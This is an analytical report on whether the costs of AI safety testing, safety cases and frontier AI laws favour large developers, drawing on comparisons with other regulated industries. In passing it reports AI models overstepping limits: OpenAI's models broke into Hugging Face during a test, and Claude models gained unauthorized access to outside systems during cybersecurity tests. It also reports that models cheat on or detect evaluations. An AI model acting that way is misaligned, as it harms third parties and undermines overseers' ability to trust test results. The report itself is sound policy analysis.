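Test design and human comparisons can be expensive, though a developer pays for them once and can reuse them for later models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build the test responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North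 Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it.

Comparing AI models with human experts takes skilled labour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected 71 attempts by human experts at RE-Bench, its set of seven research engineering tasks. At up to eight hours each, the attempts took up to 568 hours, or about $85,000 of labour at $150 an hour. Running an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps, using tools) through all seven tasks once costs $140 to $840. METR published its human results, so a newcomer can compare its own model with them without hiring experts.

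### Running the tests, and running them again

The best public figures on the cost of running evaluations come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI testing researchers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine sets of tasks, such as coding, web browsing and customer service. That is about $4,400 a model and less than $2 an attempt.

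One full run of PaperBench, an OpenAI test that asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Using the model costs about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in all. A second AI model grades the work against 8,316 criteria for another $1,320, and the agent also needs a graphics chip for 12 hours a paper.

The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On one web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40 percent for $1,577, while another scored 42 percent for $171. An experienced tester who knows which setups waste money can therefore get a similar score for about a ninth of the price. But the leaderboard publishes its costs, so a newcomer can learn much of this for free.

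One run is weak evidence because an agent's results vary between runs. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it has to succeed at the same task eight times. If every attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of success, the agent would pass all eight attempts on only 1.7 percent of tasks (0.6⁸). It therefore probably handles about a quarter of the tasks reliably and succeeds at the others a little less than half the time.

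Repeated runs matter even more when testing for a dangerous ability. A model that can carry out an attack one time in eight will fail a single attempt 87.5 percent of the time, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it can't do it. Over eight attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to 34 percent. Running each evaluation eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of PaperBench to about $76,000 per agent.

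### Why old tests shrink and new ones don't

Testers can now run some older question sets for far less than they first cost. Stanford's HELM project, which tested 30 models on 42 kinds of question in 2022, cost about $100,000. Researchers later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, which would lower the cost to between $500 and $1,000.

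This works because most questions in a large set reveal little about which model is better. Nearly every model gets the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong. A method called tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. It uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

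1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Once the answers of earlier models have revealed a and b for each question, a hundred well-chosen questions are enough to estimate θ closely.

Agent tests have far fewer tasks to cut. PaperBench contains only 20 papers, and another test in the leaderboard has 45 tasks. Each task takes many steps, so running even a few is expensive, and the result can change with the scaffold or from one attempt to the next. The best available method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts passed. It reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, which would bring the $320,000 down to between $91,000 and $160,000.

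Testers have no general method for shrinking tests in which the agent must train models itself, so they can only cut the cost by measuring less. Because many groups can't afford the full PaperBench test, OpenAI offers a version for about $4,200 that doesn't run the agent's code.

These shortcuts also help safety testers less than they help other testers. They preserve the ranking of models, but a safety tester usually wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing at all. The hardest tasks provide the best evidence of that, and filtering for medium difficulty removes them.

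### The share of training cost

One model's share of the leaderboard bill is $40,000 ÷ 9, or about $4,400, so eight runs cost about $36,000. Eight runs of PaperBench add $76,000, for a total of roughly $112,000. The table compares this total with the cost of three sizes of training run. The EvalEval article puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million.

| Training run | $112,000 as a share | Test bill that would reach 10 percent |
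|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.11% | $10 million |
| $50 million | 0.22% | $5 million |
| $5 million | 2.2% | $500,000 |

In the earlier model of rising fixed costs, the market lost a competitor when safety work raised those costs by 20 percent, but not when it raised them by 10 percent. Running these tests costs a frontier developer far less than 10 percent of what it spends on training. Even for a model that cost $5 million to train, the cost of testing would have to grow more than fourfold to reach 10 percent. Training is only part of a developer's fixed costs, so testing is an even smaller share of the total.

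Unlike frontier models, small specialized models can take more computing to test than to train. Testing a new design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics datasets, requires training it 80 times for 12 hours each, which is 80 times the computing needed to train it once for a single purpose. This is a serious problem for university groups working on scientific AI, but it doesn't affect who can compete with OpenAI.

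Developers also test unfinished versions of a model during training. If a developer ran the $112,000 set on 20 versions, it would spend $2.2 million, or 2.2 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, wants outside testers involved at this stage too, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm before release.

### Staff, isolation, safeguards and delay

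The $112,000 covers computing and automated grading but no labour. Ten people to design tests, run them and write up the results, at $500,000 each including overheads, would cost $5 million a year, about 45 times the bill for running the tests. That is 5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run and as much as a $5 million run costs. With 50 people, the share of the larger run rises to 25 percent, which is enough to matter in the free-entry model. A developer that releases several models a year can divide the cost among them, which gives the leaders some advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how many people the work needs, which outsiders can only guess.

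Isolation has become more expensive since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems four times during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

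Investigating the incidents was also a large job. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. If each review cost five cents, this stage would have cost $460,000, or four times as much as the ten tests. A newcomer that rents its test environment from a specialist could face the same kind of search, since the fault here lay in the partner's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A better-sealed environment would address only the first.

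Safeguards such as filters against biological weapons cost money to build and run, and some lawful customers will go elsewhere if the filters block them. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed such filters and the delay of the company's Mythos model among safety measures that he called commercially very costly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases. If so, only part of the cost can be attributed to safety work.

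Developers have also slowed model development. Besides slowing Astra's release, OpenAI paused parts of the model's development in early August, according to the newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026). Eleven days later, the newsletter reports, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

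Unlike the other costs, the cost of delay grows with sales. A developer that expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year loses about $19 million in revenue for each week it waits, while a startup that expects $10 million loses about $190,000. But the startup must still pay its staff while it waits. A hundred people at $500,000 each cost nearly $1 million a week, so a startup with $20 million in the bank would run out of money in about five months. A long review therefore costs the larger developer more but is more likely to bankrupt the startup.

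### Bigger budgets and falling prices

Tests need larger budgets as models become able to work for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the computing an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. It measures computing in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work.

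A tester who sets a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and may mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of ability. One AISI exercise, an attack on a simulated network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At an 80 percent success rate, one recent model could do cybersecurity tasks of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with a limit of 50 million.

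Raising the token limit also brings diminishing returns. AISI's earlier study *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

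A single attempt is still cheap at the limit of 50 million tokens, averaging about $10 and never reaching $60. But running 100 tasks eight times each would cost $8,000, and if the cost rose in proportion to the limit, a billion tokens per attempt would raise that to $160,000. Higher limits don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because an agent can check whether its code runs but not whether its medical advice is right.

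The price of any given level of AI ability is falling fast. Ben Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that it falls ninefold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) estimates fivefold to tenfold, the same as Epoch AI. Its estimate is lower than Cottier's partly because it counts the cost of running a whole test, and newer models use more tokens to finish one. It also found that the cost of running the best models rises three- to eighteenfold a year, and that the cost of running a whole test has stayed flat or risen.

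These trends are compatible because frontier developers always test the newest model, while followers test models that match the leaders' earlier ones. The table starts from the $112,000 bill and a $100 million training run. Each year, training spending grows by the historical factor of 3.09 and a follower's test costs fall fivefold.

| Year | Training run | Frontier tests, if costs triple each year | Frontier tests, if costs rise eighteenfold | Tests of a model with year-0 ability |
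|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $112,000 | $112,000 | $112,000 |
| 1 | $309 million | $336,000 | $2.0 million | $22,000 |
| 2 | $955 million | $1.0 million | $36 million | $4,500 |

If test costs triple each year, they keep pace with training costs and their share stays near 0.1 percent. If they rise eighteenfold each year, the share reaches 3.8 percent after two years and passes 20 percent after three. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and Gundlach and colleagues measured it over less than two years. If the cost of running tests ever becomes a barrier, it will affect firms trying to reach the frontier but hardly affect followers a year or two behind.

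Cottier thinks a thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, or at least 1 percent of a $100 million training run. He warns that an ability soon becomes cheap, so if nobody pays to evaluate it while it is new and expensive, people will be using it widely before anyone has studied it.

Rising token limits also tempt developers short of money to set a low limit, get a low success rate and report that their model is less dangerous than it is. Unless somebody checks, high testing costs could lead to weaker tests without reducing the number of developers.

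### Who can't afford to test

Most of those already struggling with these costs are independent researchers. Testing six models three times each on PaperBench, the sort of comparison an academic might publish, costs about $170,000. A single run of another agent test, GAIA, can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' annual travel budgets. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused its tests of new models to work on making its results more reliable. The EvalEval article points out that different groups often pay for the same tests because few publish detailed results that others could reuse.

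Besides money, evaluators need time and access to the model. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and lose access when they reach a usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes much of this to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. He adds that models increasingly cheat or recognize that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

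METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but uses access and tokens that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI provide. It lists 15 published model evaluations, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, whose developers took no part. METR didn't need their permission because anyone can download those models.

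When outsiders can't afford to test a model, the public has to rely on what its developer reports. This harm differs from the one the moat theory describes because it occurs no matter how many developers there are, but it may also reduce competition indirectly. A newcomer without a reputation could win customers with a good report from an independent tester, but a tester with little time and few tokens will probably prioritize the most capable models.

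### Does even a leader have a convincing safety case?

A newcomer might have to match the leaders' safety cases as well as their test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one example of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, makes eight main claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. The report supports its claims with evidence about how Anthropic trains its models and monitors its staff's use of them.

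Anthropic's argument that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely relies partly on its experience with its own earlier models. A firm releasing its first large model has no such experience to cite.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

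In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, published in February. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development, but judged the evidence inadequate to establish this. Models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of how well they work alone, so Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the review. Any startup could afford such a survey, but it would be no better as evidence.

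From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report.

No developer has yet produced a complete safety case that a rival would have to match, so nobody knows what one would cost. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. If a government demanded a convincing safety case tomorrow, the leading developers would probably fail along with everybody else.

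For now, a follower may find it easier than the leaders to argue that its model is safe. If limited ability is the best reason to think today's leading models are safe, it applies even more strongly to a weaker one. A newcomer six months behind can also point out that the leaders' models of similar ability didn't cause a catastrophe. As their models improve, the leaders will be the first to lose the argument from limited ability, and will then need strong evidence about their safeguards. The follower would need the same evidence later, unless it publishes its model's weights, in which case it can't monitor how people use the model.

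A follower may not be able to copy much of the leaders' evidence. In November, METR (2026) reviewed the August report's section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for this review, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. If customers or regulators began to require similar evidence, it could become a moat, because a rival would have to produce its own without seeing what had persuaded the reviewers.

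## What compliance costs did to competition in other industries

Economists have measured how costly rules affected competition in industries that have had them for much longer than AI has, in some cases over several decades. Small firms usually lose ground to large ones, but compliance costs are only one reason.

### Half a century of American rules

The broadest estimate comes from Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*. American agencies have to estimate what their major rules will cost businesses. Singla found exact yearly figures for 400 of these rules and used them to train a machine-learning model, which then extracted the costs from the text of the others, about 3,000 rules in all. Another model identified the industries each rule covered. The rules deal with matters such as pollution, workplace safety and food, but Singla left out controls on prices and market entry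 because agencies don't put a cost on those. He estimates that by 2018 the rules issued since 1970 were costing firms almost $1 trillion a year, about 5 percent of American GDP.

He then compared small and large workplaces in the same industry, state and year. When an industry's compliance costs doubled, small workplaces lost 1.5 percent of their employees and large ones gained 1.4 percent. Workplaces with fewer than 100 employees shrank, those with more than 1,000 grew, and those in between did not measurably change. Small workplaces did worst in industries where firms depend heavily on outside finance, as AI startups do.

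Singla estimates that compliance costs account for 30.8 percent of the rise in market concentration and 36.9 percent of the rise in the largest firms' markups (their prices relative to their costs). He calculated each share by multiplying the effect he measured by the growth in compliance costs between the first and last five years of his data, then dividing by the actual rise. This assumes that the differences he found between firms of different sizes add up to an effect on the whole economy. The concentration figure also covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out most startups.

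Singla found no sign that something else, such as new technology or cheap imports, hit the same industries just as the rules arrived. Small and large workplaces followed similar trends until costs jumped, and rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. This is fairly good evidence that the rules themselves affected concentration.

His measure of cost is weaker. The figures are agencies' own estimates, and Singla divided each rule's cost equally among the workplaces it covered. This method gives small workplaces a higher cost per employee even if the real cost grows with size. That probably explains part of the gap he finds between small firms, at $9,093 per employee, and large ones, at $5,246. However, a cruder measure, the number of restrictions in federal regulations, also suggests that regulation burdens small firms more. The Mercatus Center's *Regulation,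 Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* links a 10 percent increase in restrictions to about 0.5 percent fewer small firms in an industry, with no similar change among large ones.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found a different pattern in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, which measures what firms pay their staff to do compliance work. The average firm spends between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on it. According to a Cato Institute summary of the study, the share peaks at firms with around 500 employees, where it is 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. Many rules exempt small firms, and large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. But the study doesn't separately measure the cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which a newcomer has to pay first.

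The two studies agree more than they seem to. In Singla's data, small firms had lower costs per employee than large ones until the late 1990s, and they still do in retailing, so exemptions can work. But exemptions may only postpone the problem for an AI startup, which could reach a few hundred employees, and the highest compliance costs per employee, while still losing money.

Large firms seem to prefer rules without exemptions for small firms. Singla classified companies' comments on proposed rules and found that large firms tended to oppose rules that applied only to them, but had an 81 percent probability of supporting rules that also covered small firms. This fits the pattern Macedoni and Weinberger found in lobbying reports.

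### Customers who drop smaller suppliers

Rules can also favour large firms by changing what their customers do. The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, lets European regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue for mishandling personal data. Websites share such data with outside vendors that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, so each vendor adds to the website's legal risk. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. They visited each site just before the law took effect and 13 more times by early December, using a connection that appeared to be in France.

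| Change since just before the law took effect | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | No change |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the first week's increase in concentration. In a 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues calculated that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, but fell from 46 to 43 without those two companies. Websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and dropped one of them, kept Google 99 percent of the time. Google and Facebook still lost customers. The share of websites using Facebook's tools fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent, which left Facebook with a larger share of a smaller market.

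Concentration rose by 17.8 percent among websites with a tool for requesting consent and by 16.8 percent among those without one. This doesn't fit the R Street Institute's explanation that people consent more readily when they know the company asking. The websites themselves seem to have preferred large vendors. Johnson and colleagues speculate that these vendors had better products or complied better with the law.

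Of all the cases here, this one most resembles how companies buy AI models now. A hospital or bank that is legally responsible for what its AI system does has a reason to choose a well-known developer, even if the law adds nothing to a smaller developer's costs. Exempting small developers from safety rules wouldn't help them win such customers and might hurt their chances.

The effect faded as websites went back to using as many vendors as before. They may have stopped expecting fines because regulators issued none in this industry until the end of 2020. In the 2020 draft, websites whose visitors came mostly from countries with lax regulators returned to their old number of vendors by July, while those in the strictest countries took until the end of the year. The lasting change in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, also fits this explanation.

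But the vendor industry was growing anyway, and the law affected websites around the world, so there was no unaffected group of websites to compare against. Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore trust the one-week figures more than the later ones. They also had no price data, so they couldn't tell whether websites paid more.

### Banks that stay small

Exemptions can themselves affect competition. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests and report to a consumer protection agency, among other duties. Further duties start at $50 billion. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found that unusually many banks stayed just below these two sizes after the law passed. Banks did not cluster this way before the law, or at round numbers with no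 legal meaning, such as $20 billion and $40 billion.

They used the clusters to work out what the rules cost. A bank just above the threshold can either comply or shrink, and shrinking costs little at first because a bank's profit changes slowly near its best size. In their model, a bank that shrinks to the threshold gives up a share of its profit equal to

1 − (1 + d)e^(−d),

where d is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. A bank that would prefer to have $10.5 billion in assets loses 0.1 percent of its profit by staying at $10 billion, while one that would prefer $12 billion loses 1.5 percent. The size of the cluster suggests that banks are indifferent at about $11 billion, which puts the cost of complying at 0.41 percent of profit.

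Crossing the $50 billion threshold costs another 0.11 percent. For a bank of that size, the two add up to about $4.2 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. In the version they published in 2023, Alvero and colleagues also conclude that the costs are substantial but well below the banks' own estimates. AI companies' figures for the cost of safety rules might deserve similar caution.

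Even these modest costs may have helped the largest banks. In a simulation, Alvero and colleagues found that the law increased the market share of banks with more than $50 billion in assets, even though they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks held back their growth, and fewer small banks entered the market, because compliance would cost them more if they grew. The simulation doesn't prove that this happened, since very low interest rates probably discouraged new banks at the time. But after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the clusters became much smaller.

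Sullivan (2025), in a comment to the US Justice Department's task force on anticompetitive regulations, recommends phasing out small-firm relief more slowly as firms grow. A rule that gets stricter in steps would give a firm less reason to stop at any one size. AI laws that apply above a compute threshold could also encourage developers to stay below it, but only those already close to it. A developer trying to match the leaders would have to cross the threshold, whereas a bank could stop at $10 billion and still be profitable.

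### Waiting for approval

Medical devices provide some evidence against the idea that pioneers gain from safety rules. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first device of each high-risk type approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the devices that followed. Her data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Pioneers waited 7.2 months longer for approval, about 28 months compared with 21. Stern estimates that a delay of that length costs at least 7 percent of what it takes to bring a new high-risk device to market.

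Regulators' uncertainty about what evidence to ask for seems to explain the wait better than technical novelty does. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives an example from Stern's work, in which a new category of defibrillator took longer to approve even though regulators had known the technology for years. Approval became faster once the FDA had published guidelines for a type of device, and an early version of Stern's paper, presented in 2014, put the reduction in approval time for later entrants at about 40 percent. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they couldn't afford the wait.

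Like these devices, AI safety cases have no settled standard for what they should contain. If a government began to require them, the first developer to apply would help establish that standard, and later applicants could follow it without paying for the first developer's mistakes. The requirement would then favor later applicants over the first, at least if the regulator published what it had learned.

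Being first can still be profitable. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, puts the delay at 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies three to four years without a direct competitor. Stern (2013) notes that her data include only devices that won approval, so they leave out firms that gave up or never applied.

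It is hard to say how much of a medical device's cost comes from the approval process. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) gives average approval costs of $75 million for the riskiest devices, which need clinical trials, and $24 million for moderate-risk ones, whose makers must show that the device resembles one already on sale. But companies would run some of those trials even if regulators didn't require them, to find out whether their devices worked.

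Large passenger aircraft have the same problem on a bigger scale. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of them, and their engineers would need many of the required test flights even without regulation. Approval alone doesn't keep a rival in this market either. Canada's Bombardier won certification for its C Series jet in 2015, but the project had strained its finances, and Airbus took control of it in 2018. Cruise ended similarly, because its parent company was unwilling to keep funding it even after it had won its permits. Driverless cars resemble aircraft in this respect more than AI models do, because most of the cost of a frontier model goes into training, which is easier to separate from safety testing.

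Rogers avoids the problem of dividing up costs by studying what happened when the FDA moved some types of medical device to a less demanding class. After types such as soft contact lenses moved from the strictest class to the middle one, entry by firms that had never had a device approved rose tenfold compared with similar types that hadn't moved. Entry by firms already selling other devices rose fourfold. When devices moved from the middle class to the lowest, which requires little more than registration, the number of new entrants rose by 200 percent and the price of procedures using the devices fell by 25 percent.

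This is stronger evidence for the moat theory than Singla's, because the rules changed for some products and not others, at times that firms couldn't easily predict. Small firms and firms with little FDA experience increased their innovation most. Rogers concludes that knowledge of how to win approval stays inside the firms that acquire it. Published guidelines evidently help followers but don't fully make up for a lack of experience.

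The extra competition did little harm to patients. Serious injuries and deaths didn't rise significantly after devices left the strictest class, and adverse events fell after devices moved to the lowest one. Rogers suggests that approval had protected makers from lawsuits, so losing it gave them a stronger reason to make their devices safe. Safety improved most at large firms, since a small firm can escape a large court judgment by going bankrupt. A small AI developer could do the same if liability replaced testing.

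Required testing can also create a market. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared medical device rules in the United States and Europe. They estimated that without the information from required tests, buyers' fear of bad products would shut the market down. They judged American requirements to be close to optimal, and thought Europe could increase the benefits of its device market by 20 percent with more testing before sale. Hospitals and insurers that now hesitate to rely on AI might likewise buy more of it from unfamiliar firms if they could trust the test results.

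Rogers' findings apply only to established products, because the FDA relaxes its rules once a type of device has been on sale long enough to reveal its risks. An AI model with no abilities beyond those its competitors' models have had for a year or two is in a similar position, and a lighter review of such models might let many more developers enter the market at little extra risk. A frontier model with a new and dangerous ability is more like a new high-risk device, and the contact lens results don't show how much testing it needs.

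## Which developers AI safety laws actually bind

American frontier AI laws impose almost no duties on small firms, but the European Union's rules can cover a startup that has spent $1 million training its own model. California, New York and the EU all use compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a law's duties apply. Some capable models already fall below the American threshold.

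Three invented firms show which developers each rule covers. The startup has 12 staff and $3 million in revenue, and it spent $1 million training a general-purpose language model. The laboratory has 150 staff and $3 billion from investors but sells nothing, and its only model cost $200 million to train. The leading company has $20 billion in revenue and spent $500 million training its newest model. O'Keefe and Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, estimate that 10^26 training operations (single additions or multiplications) cost roughly $100 million in 2023. At that price, the startup used 10^24 operations, the laboratory 2 × 10^26 and the leading company 5 × 10^26.

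| | Startup | Laboratory without revenue | Leading company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Short report at each release, incident reports | The same, plus a safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nothing | As in California, with less time to report incidents | As in California, plus registration and a fee |
| EU AI Act, if the firm offers its model in Europe | Documentation and a copyright policy | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same as the laboratory |
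| Federal testing framework | Nothing | Voluntary | Voluntary on paper |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has many more obligations.

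Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with facts such as the supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for handling ten topics, including outside testing, cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally. It must summarize its risk assessments for each new frontier model and send the state a confidential summary about internal use, normally every three months.

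The startup has none of these duties, and apparently still wouldn't if it fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must have used enough computing itself to pass the compute threshold. The laboratory passes that threshold but not the revenue threshold. Its short report is due only when it makes the model available to others, so until then it has little to do beyond reporting incidents. If Google took control of the laboratory, Google's revenue would count too, and the laboratory would have all the duties.

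New York's RAISE Act copies both thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the state's costs in running the law. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since the act sets no safety test that developers must pass first. Only large developers face the act's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

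An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IBM and Meta argued that the bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers, PYMNTS reported, while its sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it would reach only companies spending at least $100 million on training. Bores was right that it would spare small startups, but a laboratory that spent that much would have owed the heaviest duties before it had any customers. The final version uses California's revenue threshold instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

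Good figures for the cost of these laws are hard to find. Suppose a large developer needs ten people, at $500,000 each, to maintain the framework and write the reports. That $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and 0.025 percent for the leading company. This favors the bigger firm, but both can afford it. The startup in the R Street Institute's example of a $2 million compliance bill would pay nothing under these laws. The leaders' extra cost is probably lower than $5 million because, according to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

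California's legislators produced this light version by weakening a stricter one to answer opponents. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

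SB 53 didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because the law defines incidents narrowly. Most kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The next month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

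Developers may soon face heavier duties. Illinois has passed a frontier law that requires outside evaluation, a requirement that California and New York both dropped. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies in September 2026 for recommendations on mandatory independent verification. Outside evaluators are already short of time, so mandatory verification could delay companies that aren't their first priority.

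### The European Union

The EU's thresholds are much lower. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts the first at 10^23 operations, above which a developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity. The European AI Office can impose these additional duties on the developer of a smaller model that it judges to pose a systemic risk.

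At 2023 prices, 10^23 operations cost about $100,000, so the startup is well above the first threshold. Its paperwork is modest, but the act as adopted in 2024 lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be about five times the startup's revenue. Fines must be proportionate, so regulators would be very unlikely to impose that on a 12-person firm for late documents, but its investors might still worry.

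The second threshold matters more for competition. Training a model with 10^25 operations cost about $10 million at 2023 prices, which a moderately successful startup could raise. The test runs priced earlier would add only about 1 percent to that, but a safety team of ten, again at $500,000 each, would add 50 percent. Of all these rules, this one seems the most likely to burden a serious newcomer with limited funds.

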